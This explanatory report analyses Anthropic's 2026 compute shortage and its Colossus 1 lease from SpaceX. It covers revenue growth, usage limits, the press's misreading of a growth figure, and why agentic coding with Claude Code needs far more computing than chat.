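# Why Anthropic needed Colossus 1: its computing shortage and revenue surge in 2026

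## What did Anthropic agree with SpaceX in May 2026?

Anthropic and SpaceX announced the Colossus 1 lease on 6 May 2026. It lets Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, use all the computing capacity of a large data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The data center belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns a competing AI developer. According to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, Anthropic had by then been struggling to meet the needs of software developers and had responded with strict caps on use.

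### Anthropic, Claude and how customers pay

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, and two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, lead it (Fortune, 2026). Its offices are in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator in October before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. This legal form requires it to balance its shareholders' profits with the interests of the people it affects and with a stated purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI.

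Claude is a family of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write and carry out tasks. Anthropic offers it in several classes, and Opus is larger and more expensive to run than Sonnet or Haiku. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. For example, if a programmer asks it to write tests for part of a program, run them and fix whatever fails, it reads and edits the files and runs the commands itself. Several copies can work at once, with a lead agent that assigns subtasks and merges the results, according to Anthropic's *Overview* of the tool.

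Customers can pay in two ways, one of which is a fixed-price subscription. Pro and Max are the plans for individuals, and Team and Enterprise are for organisations. In June 2026 Pro cost $20 a month and Max $100 or $200, according to Zenken's *Claude Pricing Guide* (2026). Because the price is fixed, Anthropic limits how much each subscriber can use. The main limit resets five hours after the user's first message, and a second one covers the week. Chat and Claude Code count towards the same limits, and long conversations use them up faster. Anthropic reserves the right to change these limits to manage capacity.

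The other way to pay is by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Businesses that build Claude into their own software pay this way through the API, the interface that connects their programs to the model. Anthropic caps how many requests and tokens they can send and receive per minute, instead of giving them a five-hour allowance. The caps are higher for customers who have paid in more. A program that exceeds a cap gets an error message and has to wait.

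Usage-based charges brought in about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The other fifth includes Team and Enterprise subscriptions as well as Pro and Max, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the same filing. Individual subscribers therefore brought in less than 20%, possibly much less.

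### Training and inference

Both kinds of customer need compute, the capacity of the specialised chips that AI runs on. AI companies use it for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts and produces text well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The compute needed for training depends on the developer's own plans, while the compute needed for inference changes hour by hour with customer use. A company with too little compute for inference must turn users away, slow the service or limit how much they can use it.

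According to Kahn's account of the filing, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A company that spends far more on research than on serving customers can in principle get more inference capacity by training less, but it then risks falling behind with its next model.

Tom Brown, who is in charge of compute at Anthropic, wrote in May that Colossus 1 was for inference, according to the Business Insider story *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

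### The announcement of 6 May

Anthropic presented the deal at its developer conference in San Francisco. It would get all of Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 megawatts of new capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the type of chip on which many AI models run. The capacity would be available "within the month". Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* also set out three changes for customers, all with effect from that day:

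- Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans and on Enterprise plans that charge per seat.
- It stopped reducing the Claude Code limits of Pro and Max subscribers at peak hours.
- It raised the API limits for its Opus models.

API limits rose the most, at least for small customers. According to MindStudio, the cap on Opus output rose from 8,000 to 80,000 tokens a minute on the lowest tier, and the input cap rose from 2 million to 10 million on the highest numbered tier. Anyone running several agents at once can easily hit a cap of 8,000 tokens a minute.

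Subscribers gained less than "doubled" suggests because, as gentic.news pointed out, the weekly caps did not change on 6 May. A programmer who used to run out of allowance halfway through an afternoon could now keep going, but one who worked that hard every day would reach the weekly cap sooner. On 13 May, Anthropic raised the weekly limit for Claude Code by 50% as a temporary offer, according to its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*.

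Anthropic said the Memphis site was meant to benefit Pro and Max subscribers. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) names the same two groups, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei gave the same purpose on stage. This is a little surprising, because those plans bring in a small share of revenue. But computing capacity is partly interchangeable, so moving subscribers to chips in Memphis would free up chips elsewhere for API customers. That may be why Anthropic could raise the API limits on the same day, but this is a guess, because Anthropic has not published how it divides its machines.

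It is also unclear how much of the increase in limits came from Colossus 1. Anthropic credited both the SpaceX deal and its "other recent compute deals", and it raised the limits before it could have had the whole site. SpaceX later disclosed that capacity would build up over May and June.

### The owner of the site

Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the Grok models, began building Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux building in April 2024. SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*), and the combined AI business now trades as SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI still owns the chips and Anthropic only uses them, so "lease" is a loose word for the arrangement, which SpaceX calls "Cloud Services Agreements".

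Anthropic was thus renting from a competitor. According to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk explained that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. The two companies also expressed interest in developing data centers in orbit, without committing to any.

Anthropic and SpaceX did not disclose the price at first, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted. SpaceX revealed it two weeks later in its S-1, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and some at Colossus 2.

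### Run-rate revenue, recognised revenue and operating profit

That price comes to $15 billion a year. How heavy a burden this is depends on which of Anthropic's financial figures it is compared with, and the figures people cite measure quite different things.

A hypothetical company sells $1 million of AI use in January. Its monthly sales then rise by $1 million each month, reaching $6 million in June. Its costs stay at $4 million a month.

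| | January–March | April–June | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | $6 million | $15 million | $21 million |
| Operating costs | $12 million | $12 million | $24 million |
| Operating result | –$6 million | +$3 million | –$3 million |

Recognised revenue is what a company books for a period under accounting rules, which for the invented company is $21 million for the half-year. Run-rate revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a year, so at the end of June it is $72 million, or June's $6 million times twelve. Both figures are valid, but run-rate revenue is a projection that holds only if customers keep spending at June's pace. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The invented company makes an operating profit in the second quarter but an operating loss over the half-year.

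Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying the last 28 days of use-based sales by 13 and adding a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report, based on an unnamed source, that Willison (2026) quotes. Its run-rate exceeded $30 billion when it signed with SpaceX. Its recognised revenue for the whole first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. The difference matters because, as Kahn points out, many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

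The net result is what remains after interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Suppose the invented company had borrowed from investors who can turn their loans into shares. If the company's value rises sharply, the right to convert becomes more valuable too, and the accounts show that increase as a loss although no cash has left the business. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, and most of it arose in this way, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Operating profit excludes these changes in value, so it is the better guide to whether selling Claude covers its costs.

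### Megawatts, and 300 of them

The industry mostly measures a data center's size by electrical power, because chips become faster with each generation and a count of them is a poor measure. Power supply and cooling limit how many chips a building can run, and they usually take longer to expand than the chips take to install. Power also suits contracts that run years ahead, since buyer and seller can agree on a number of megawatts before they know which chips will use them.

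Dividing Colossus 1's 300 megawatts by its 220,000 GPUs gives about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, roughly what a small electric heater draws. This includes each GPU's share of the server's other parts, such as ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) independently estimates 340 megawatts for the computing equipment, based on satellite images, permits and company statements. With the roughly 230,000 GPUs in earlier reports, that is about 1.5 kilowatts each, so Anthropic's round numbers are plausible.

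Megawatts are only a rough measure of how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI estimates that each of the site's 30,000 newest GPUs needs about 1.5 times as much power as an older one but does about 2.5 times as much computing.

The 300 megawatts from Colossus 1 is small compared with Anthropic's other contracts. In the same announcement, Anthropic listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts (5,000 megawatts), with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and one with Google and the chip company Broadcom for another 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Together, these add up to as much as 10 gigawatts, more than thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1. Anthropic had also agreed to $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud and a $50 billion program of American data centers with the infrastructure company Fluidstack. But in May 2026 it needed 300 megawatts immediately, and it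 got them from a competitor whose owner had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier that year.

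## How fast did Anthropic's revenue and usage grow?

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in early April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. Its recognised revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026. The company had planned for growth of at most tenfold a year, but for a few months it grew much faster.

### Run-rate revenue from January to May

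Most of the run-rate figures come from Anthropic's own announcements of funding rounds and computing deals, which Willison (2026) has collected with their dates. VentureBeat adds a figure for March.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic, looking back in April |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic's funding announcement |
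| March 2026 | $19 billion | VentureBeat |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | Anthropic's announcement with Google and Broadcom |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Anthropic's funding announcement of 28 May |

The last figure has no exact date, because Anthropic (2026) wrote on 28 May only that its run-rate had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month".

Growth sped up within the first quarter. The run-rate rose by 56% in the six weeks to 12 February, then more than doubled over the next seven and a half weeks. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about $24 billion by 6 April, at least $6 billion less than the actual figure.

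Articles about the SpaceX deal in early May still quoted the month-old figure of $30 billion. The run-rate was probably above $40 billion when the companies announced the lease, since it passed $47 billion the same month.

Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue from roughly the last four weeks of sales, so the figure lags slightly when sales are growing this fast. Nobody has audited the run-rate figures. Anthropic's amended prospectus leaves the space for run-rate revenue on 31 October blank, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

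### Recognised revenue, forecast and actual

News reports on 20 and 21 May gave the first detailed picture of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company expected $10.9 billion in the June quarter, up from $4.8 billion in the March quarter. According to Quartz, Anthropic had given investors these figures during a funding round. Quartz credits a separate figure, an expected operating profit of $559 million, to a Reuters report with an unnamed source. Other outlets carried the Reuters report the next day, including NewKerala in *Anthropic Nears First Profitable Quarter on $10.9B Revenue Surge* (2026).

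Anthropic's forecast for the June quarter turned out to be too low, even though a company raising money has reasons to be optimistic. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported that Bloomberg saw documents in August with a preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion. The figure in the later filings was $11.555 billion, 6% above the forecast. Revenue for the March quarter was $4.731 billion, slightly below what investors had heard. Williams (2026), who read all 421 pages of the S-1, gives the same two figures in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, rounded to the nearest $100 million.

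The table below compares them with the quarters of 2025, using the filed figures and Bloomberg's figure for the second quarter. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 were calculated by subtraction from longer totals that Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, takes from the filings: $2.545 billion for the first nine months and $4.585 billion for the year.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Compared with previous quarter | Compared with a year earlier |
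|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 2.1 times | |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8 times | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 1.5 times | |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.3 times | 12.6 times |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4 times | 14.7 times |

Anthropic's revenue growth had been slowing before it surged. Revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 1.5 times that of the quarter before, a pace of a little under fivefold a year. A forecast for 2026 based on that quarter alone would have been well below the roughly tenfold growth that the longer record suggested. Annual revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), so it grew about ninefold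 and then about twelvefold.

Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's first-half revenue was $16.3 billion, up 1,300% from $1.16 billion, or about 14 times as much.

The accounts also show that Anthropic's run-rate figures fairly described its sales at the time. Revenue of $4.73 billion in a quarter is equivalent to $18.9 billion a year, which lies between the run-rates of $9 billion at the start of that quarter and $30 billion just after its end. Revenue in the June quarter was equivalent to $46.2 billion a year, close to the run-rate Anthropic announced for May. If Anthropic had been counting sales that never arrived, its recognised revenue would have fallen well short of the run-rate.

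### What Amodei meant by 80x

At the developer conference on 6 May, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was short of computing because it had grown faster than planned. He said revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80x in the first quarter, while the company had planned for anything from slight growth to 10x (CEOInterviews, *Dario Amodei on company growth*).

To annualise a quarter's growth is to ask how large the business would become if it kept up the same pace for four quarters. Growth multiplies, so a company that doubles every quarter becomes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as large in a year. Working backwards from a yearly figure to a quarterly one therefore means taking the fourth root:

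- 80x a year is 80^(1/4) ≈ 2.99x a quarter.
- 10x a year is 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78x a quarter.

In other words, Amodei was describing a business that had roughly tripled in three months, when the most ambitious plan had it growing by 78%. If demand at the start of the year is 100, the two paths look like this:

| | Planned (10x a year) | At the first-quarter pace (80x a year) | Demand divided by plan |
|---|---|---|---|
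| Start of year | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| After one quarter | 178 | 299 | 1.7 |
| After two quarters | 316 | 894 | 2.8 |
| After a full year | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8.0 |

Demand at the end of March was about 1.7 times the plan. A company that had bought just enough computing for tenfold growth could have served about 60% of that demand. If the pace had held until the end of June, demand would have been 2.8 times the plan, and the same company could have served only 35% of it. Such a shortage gets worse quickly even if new capacity arrives on schedule.

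These ratios depend on Anthropic having bought computing for tenfold growth, the top of the range Amodei gave. If it had actually bought for fivefold growth, near its pace in late 2025, demand would have been twice the plan after one quarter and four times the plan after two. The ratios also use revenue as a proxy for computing, although the computing needed per dollar of revenue varies with the model, the price and the task. Amodei gave one number for revenue and usage together, and only revenue can be checked against published figures.

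The 1.7 also doesn't measure how much demand Anthropic turned away, because customers pay only for the use that the company manages to serve. If revenue tripled, Anthropic had found enough computing to serve that much use, whether from spare capacity, more efficient software or machines meant for research. Any demand it could not serve would be in addition to that.

### Checking the claim

The run-rate series supports the 80x figure. At that pace, $9 billion at the end of December becomes about $27 billion at the end of March, which falls between VentureBeat's $19 billion for some point in March and Anthropic's "over $30 billion" on 6 April. If the April figure was exactly $30 billion, growth over the 96 days from the end of December works out to a yearly pace of about 97x. If Anthropic had already reached $30 billion on 31 March, the pace would be above 120x. A week makes this much difference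 because annualising raises any error in a quarter's growth to the fourth power, so 80x is best taken as a rough figure.

Recognised revenue gives lower growth rates than the run-rate does. Revenue in the March quarter was 2.3 times that of the December quarter, which annualises to about 29x. The June quarter's growth annualises to about 36x. These rates are lower mainly because each quarterly total combines three months of sales, so comparing two totals mixes the surge of February and March with the slower growth before it. Comparing the run-rate at the start and end of the quarter measures only the growth during that quarter. Revenue was up less than thirteenfold from the same quarter of 2025.

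The run-rate is the most useful of these measures for judging capacity needs, because a data center has to handle today's requests even if the average load over the quarter was lower.

The 80x pace may have lasted into May. At that pace, the run-rate would have grown from $30 billion to $47 billion in about 37 days, reaching $47 billion around 13 May. The pace did not last much longer, because two full quarters of it would have brought the run-rate to about $80 billion by the end of June. Sacra estimates that the run-rate was $65 billion in July and reached $80 billion only at the end of October. Tenfold annual growth, the top of the planned range, would have taken the run-rate from $9 billion to about $31 billion by mid-July. Summer demand was therefore about twice the most Anthropic had planned for. That is less than the 2.8 times in the table, but still far too much for the capacity bought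 on that plan.

### How the press misreported it

Several outlets misreported Amodei's 80x figure. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that first-quarter revenue and usage had grown 80-fold from a year earlier. That would have required about $30 billion of revenue in the quarter, more than six times what Anthropic booked. CEOInterviews makes the same mistake in its summary of the video, directly below the correct quotation.

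Anthropic's annualised revenue rose threefold to $30 billion in one quarter, according to a Fortune article, a pace that would produce 80-fold growth over a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article correctly says that the growth was "on an annualized basis", but its headline, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, overstates it. Growth of 80-fold in one quarter would have taken the run-rate from $9 billion to $720 billion.

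The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* describes an 80-fold increase over two years, with the run-rate expected to pass $50 billion by the end of July. The run-rate was $4 billion in July 2025, according to the article, so it would have grown about twelvefold in the second of those years.

VentureBeat reported the quotation accurately but wrote in a caption that the growth had outstripped Anthropic's forecasts "by a factor of eight". Eight is the ratio of the actual yearly growth rate to the forecast one. Demand was perhaps twice the plan in early May, and would have reached eight times the plan only after a full year at that pace. This matters for judging the SpaceX deal because no single data center could have filled an eightfold gap.

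Amodei did not offer the 80x as a forecast either. He said on stage that he hoped growth would not continue at that rate and that he would prefer "a mere 10x", according to *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, traeai's write-up of the talk.

### Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills the customer and keeps part of the money. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20 (an invented share). Anthropic can record the sale as $100 of revenue and $20 of costs (gross accounting) or as $80 of revenue (net accounting), and its profit is the same either way.

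Anthropic reports revenue using the gross method, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026), an analyst's note from June, before the S-1 was public. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI has argued internally that this method overstated Anthropic's $30 billion run-rate by about $8 billion. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor and has an interest in a high estimate of the overstatement, but if its figure is right, the run-rate was about $22 billion.

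In the first quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion before deducting the cloud companies' share. OpenAI's was about $5.7 billion, according to a report by The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, so the deduction widens OpenAI's lead.

The summer comparison is less certain. Lipschultz and Metz compare Anthropic's $47 billion run-rate from May with over $40 billion for OpenAI, and warn that the companies may not calculate the figures in the same way. OpenAI's $8 billion deduction is 27% of $30 billion, and taking 27% off $47 billion leaves about $34 billion, which would put Anthropic behind. But OpenAI's figure comes from a later report, published by mid-August, and Anthropic was growing fast in the meantime. If Sacra's July estimate of $65 billion for Anthropic is about right, the same percentage deduction leaves $47 billion or $48 billion. Anthropic had therefore probably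 overtaken OpenAI by the summer under either method, unless a much larger share of its sales had moved to the cloud companies since April.

The choice of method hardly affects the growth rates, because deducting the same share of revenue at the start and end of a period leaves the ratio unchanged. The 80x figure would be wrong only if the share of sales made through cloud companies had changed a great deal within the quarter.

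### Businesses that pay by use

About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, according to Kahn's account of the S-1. Much of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. The company reported net revenue retention of approximately 900% on 30 September. This measure normally compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, so 900% would mean their spending had grown about ninefold. Total revenue in that quarter was about twelve times that of a year before. If the measure covers all customers, those who were already paying a year earlier accounted for roughly three-quarters of the quarter's revenue.

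That makes demand hard to predict. A company can anticipate new customers because they negotiate, sign and set up accounts first. But an existing customer paying by the token can multiply its use without telling Anthropic, by letting more employees use Claude or giving Claude longer jobs.

Spending is also concentrated among large customers. In early May, VentureBeat reported that more than 1,000 businesses were spending over $1 million a year on Claude, twice as many as in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez names Uber and Netflix among the corporate customers behind the growth. Sacra's summary of the November filing gives a fuller breakdown for the year to 30 September:

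- About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 and together brought in 74% of revenue.
- About 40 million smaller customers brought in the other 26%, which is around $230 each.
- The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none for more than 10%.

Five customers brought in so much of Anthropic's revenue that a decision by one of them could noticeably change how much computing the company needed. Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of revenue over the same nine months.

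### New consumers after the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic also gained many individual users in early 2026. After it refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, which barred it from military work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and sign-ups for Anthropic's products then surged, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn't*. The newsletter also credits new products such as Claude Cowork and Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February, which promised to keep Claude ad-free. It gives no sign-up figures, so the effect of each cause is unclear.

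The influx can explain only a little of the revenue growth. A million new Pro subscribers at $20 a month would add $240 million to the run-rate, about 1% of the $21 billion that Anthropic gained between the end of December and early April. The influx may have increased demand for computing more than it increased revenue, because free users use computing capacity without paying, and heavy users pay the same subscription price as light users.

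The dispute may also have cost Anthropic some sales to businesses. VentureBeat reported that more than a hundred enterprise customers had expressed doubts about staying, and Anthropic warned that it could lose billions in revenue. The June-quarter results show no sign of a loss on that scale, though revenue might have been higher without the dispute.

### Claude Code

Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its public launch in mid-2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate at the time. VentureBeat calls Anthropic's growth "to a remarkable degree, a single-product story" about Claude Code, but by this measure most of the revenue came from elsewhere. The 18% figure probably understates the importance of programming, because other companies' coding tools also use Claude through the API. It also predates the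 steepest part of the surge.

Use of Claude Code grew faster than Anthropic's revenue. Between the start of the year and February, Claude Code's weekly users doubled and its business subscriptions quadrupled, while Anthropic's total run-rate revenue rose by just over half. The average developer using Claude Code now spends 20 hours a week with it, according to VentureBeat.

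## Why does agentic coding need so much more computing than chat?

A chatbot typically runs the model once for each question. A coding agent runs it again after almost every file it opens or command it executes, and each time the model processes the whole conversation so far. One request from a developer can lead to dozens of model calls, each with more text than the last. Caching removes most of the repeated work, but the stored text still takes up memory.

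### The agent loop

A language model can't open a file or run a program itself. It can only produce text, and some of that text is a request to use a tool. Claude Code carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* goes through the steps for a developer who wants one failing test fixed:

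1. Claude Code sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the tools and the developer's message. The model replies with a request to read the test file.
2. Claude Code adds the file to the conversation and sends it all again. The model requests the code that the test checks.
3. Claude Code sends the conversation with both files in it, and the model replies with an edit.
4. Claude Code makes the edit and reports the result. The model asks it to run the tests.
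5. Claude Code sends the test output. The tests have passed, so the model writes a short summary and requests no more tools, which ends the loop.

This small repair took five model calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 real sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The average request led to about nine model calls and took just over four minutes. The 43 developers came from the researchers' own circle, so other workplaces may differ. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) examined a smaller set of Claude Code sessions, also from a university lab, and found that, at the median, tool results triggered 20 times as many model calls as users' messages did.

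### Input, output and caching

A model can process input tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill, but it then writes its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 runs of the model. Each output token keeps a chip busy for longer than an input token does, and Anthropic charges about five times as much for it.

Agents take in far more text than they write. In the median Claude Code call that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model received about 126,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 857 new ones, and wrote 252.

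Without caching, the model would have to process those 126,000 tokens from scratch at every call. For each token, the model computes intermediate values that it needs again whenever later text refers back to that token. The server can store these values, known as the key-value cache, and load them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for tokens read from the cache, and up to twice the normal price for tokens written to it.

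### A worked example

Suppose a coding session starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each further call adds 2,000 tokens of tool results and the model's own replies. After 50 calls, the model has received this much input:

50 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 1,000,000 + 2,450,000 = 3,450,000 tokens

Only 118,000 of these tokens (20,000 + 49 × 2,000) are new. A perfect cache would supply the other 3.33 million, or 97% of the total.

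The table compares this session with a three-question chat in which the context grows from 500 to 1,000 and then 1,500 tokens. The assumed output is 250 tokens per agent call and 300 per chat answer. The costs are based on Anthropic's June 2026 prices for its Opus models: $0.50 per million tokens for reading from the cache, $6.25 for writing to it and $25 for output.

| | Short chat | One agent | Agent divided by chat | Three agents |
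|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 3 | 50 | 17 | 150 |
| Input without caching | 3,000 | 3,450,000 | 1,150 | 10,350,000 |
| New input with perfect caching | 1,500 | 118,000 | 79 | 354,000 |
| Output | 900 | 12,500 | 14 | 37,500 |
| Cost with caching | $0.03 | $2.72 | 83 | $8.15 |

The agent uses 14 times or 1,150 times as many tokens as the chat, depending on which tokens are counted. Cost is probably the best single measure because it weights cached tokens lightly and output tokens heavily, but prices are only a rough guide to how much chip time each kind of token takes.

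The invented session is fairly realistic. In the Claude sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the context usually grew by about 1,700 tokens per call. The example's 50 calls fall between the median of about 16 per session and the mean of about 82. Cache reads make up 61% of the example's cost and 59.5% of the cost in their data, even though each cached token is cheap. Without caching, the example would cost about $17.60.

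Long sessions use especially large amounts of computing because total input grows faster than the number of calls. With 100 calls instead of 50, the session in the example would need 11.9 million input tokens, about 3.4 times as many. This is why Anthropic advises developers to clear the conversation between unrelated tasks. Claude Code can also replace a long conversation with a summary, although the model first has to read the conversation to write one.

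### What caching still costs

Caching saves computation but uses memory, because the server has to keep the stored values while the agent waits for a test to finish or for the developer to reply. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) gives their size as 144 KiB per token for Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, the chat in the example ends with about 0.2 GiB of stored values and the agent with 16 GiB, roughly as much memory as the model itself needs. The figure for Claude isn't public.

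Memory limits how many people a chip can serve at once. When a chip generates text, it reads the model's parameters from memory once for a whole batch of users, so serving more users together lowers the cost per user. But each user's conversation needs its own cache in memory. Tiwari and colleagues point out that long contexts leave room for fewer sessions in a batch, which reduces the total tokens a chip can produce.

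Each output token also takes more computing when the context is long. In a step called attention, a standard model compares the current token with all the earlier ones. The cache saves it from recomputing the earlier tokens' values, but it still has to read them. To write one token at the end of the example session, it reads the values of 118,000 tokens, compared with 1,500 in the chat. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex slowed from about 43 tokens a second with short contexts to 29 with contexts near 185,000 tokens, while Claude slowed only with the longest contexts. Other factors, such as how busy the servers were, may also have affected these speeds.

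When a session pauses, servers can move its cache to cheaper memory or to disks, or delete it. Anthropic keeps the cache for an hour after the most recent call for subscribers, and for five minutes by default for API customers. If a developer in the example takes a long lunch before the final call and the cache expires, the model has to process the whole context again, which raises the session's newly processed input from 118,000 to 234,000 tokens.

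Such pauses are common. In data from Zhu and colleagues, the cache supplied 95.7% of all input. Only 19% of the tokens the model did have to process were new to it, and much of the rest was text the cache had lost while the developer was reading, thinking or typing. The researchers calculated that keeping every cache for an hour instead of a minute would raise the cache's share of input from 85.4% to 98.6%, but paused sessions would then need about seven times as much storage. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between using memory to hold idle sessions and using computation to reprocess old text.

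Better software can ease this trade-off. Tiwari and colleagues wrote a program that uses an agent's last tool request to predict how soon the agent will need its cache again. In their tests, agents finished their sessions up to 3.5 times as fast as with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Anthropic runs its own systems, so it may already have made similar gains.

### Several agents at once

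By spring 2026, developers could use Claude Code to run several agents at once or to keep agents working while they were away:

- Subagents take over part of a job, such as searching a long log file. Each has its own context and returns only its answer to the main agent.
- Agent teams consist of several full copies of Claude Code that work on one project and send each other messages. They are experimental, and users have to switch them on.
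- Background sessions carry on while the developer does something else. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking such costs, describes a dashboard for starting and monitoring many of them.
- Scheduled sessions repeat a task at set intervals. Each repetition sends the session's whole conversation to the model again, even if nobody is at the keyboard.

Three agents like the one in the example, running side by side, need three times as much of everything in the time one agent would take, including 354,000 tokens of cache at once.

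However, splitting a job among agents doesn't always increase the total. If three agents divided the example's work neatly and made 17 calls each, total input would fall from 3.45 million to 1.84 million tokens, because no agent would build up a long context. New input would rise from 118,000 to 156,000 tokens, because each agent would have to read the starting material. Real jobs rarely divide this neatly, and Anthropic warns that a subagent sometimes has to reread material already in the main session's context. Parallel agents probably increase demand mostly by letting one developer start more work.

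### Published multiples

The most widely quoted multiples come from Anthropic's June 2025 engineering post about its multi-agent research system. Anthropic wrote that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. These figures come from the company's own data and concern research rather than programming. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks involved less work that could be done in parallel than research did, so 15 is a poor estimate for Claude Code.

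According to Anthropic's current Claude Code documentation, agent teams use about 7 times as many tokens as standard Claude Code sessions when the team members run in plan mode, in which an agent explores the code and proposes a plan before changing anything. A standard session already uses far more tokens than a chat.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger gap. Eight models each attempted 500 real programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, four times. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round conversation about code. This is close to the 1,150 in the worked example, and both figures are so high because they count all input, including text the model had already seen. The 1,200 figure is a good measure of how much text passes through the model, but it greatly overstates the difference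 in computing when caching works.

Tiwari and colleagues instead compared the ratio of input tokens to output tokens. Ignoring caching, it was about 21 times as high for their coding agents as for chatbots. The ratio reflects the kind of work, not the amount, so a short agent session could have the same ratio as a long one.

Token use also varies a lot from task to task and model to model. In tests by Bai and colleagues, a model's largest attempt at a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as its smallest attempt at the same problem, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Attempts that used more tokens were often no more successful, and in many of them the agent kept opening and editing the same files. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's newest model in the study, used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than OpenAI's GPT-5. If Anthropic's later models also used more tokens than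 OpenAI's, Anthropic's customers would have needed more computing for the same work, but the study doesn't cover the models Anthropic was selling in May 2026.

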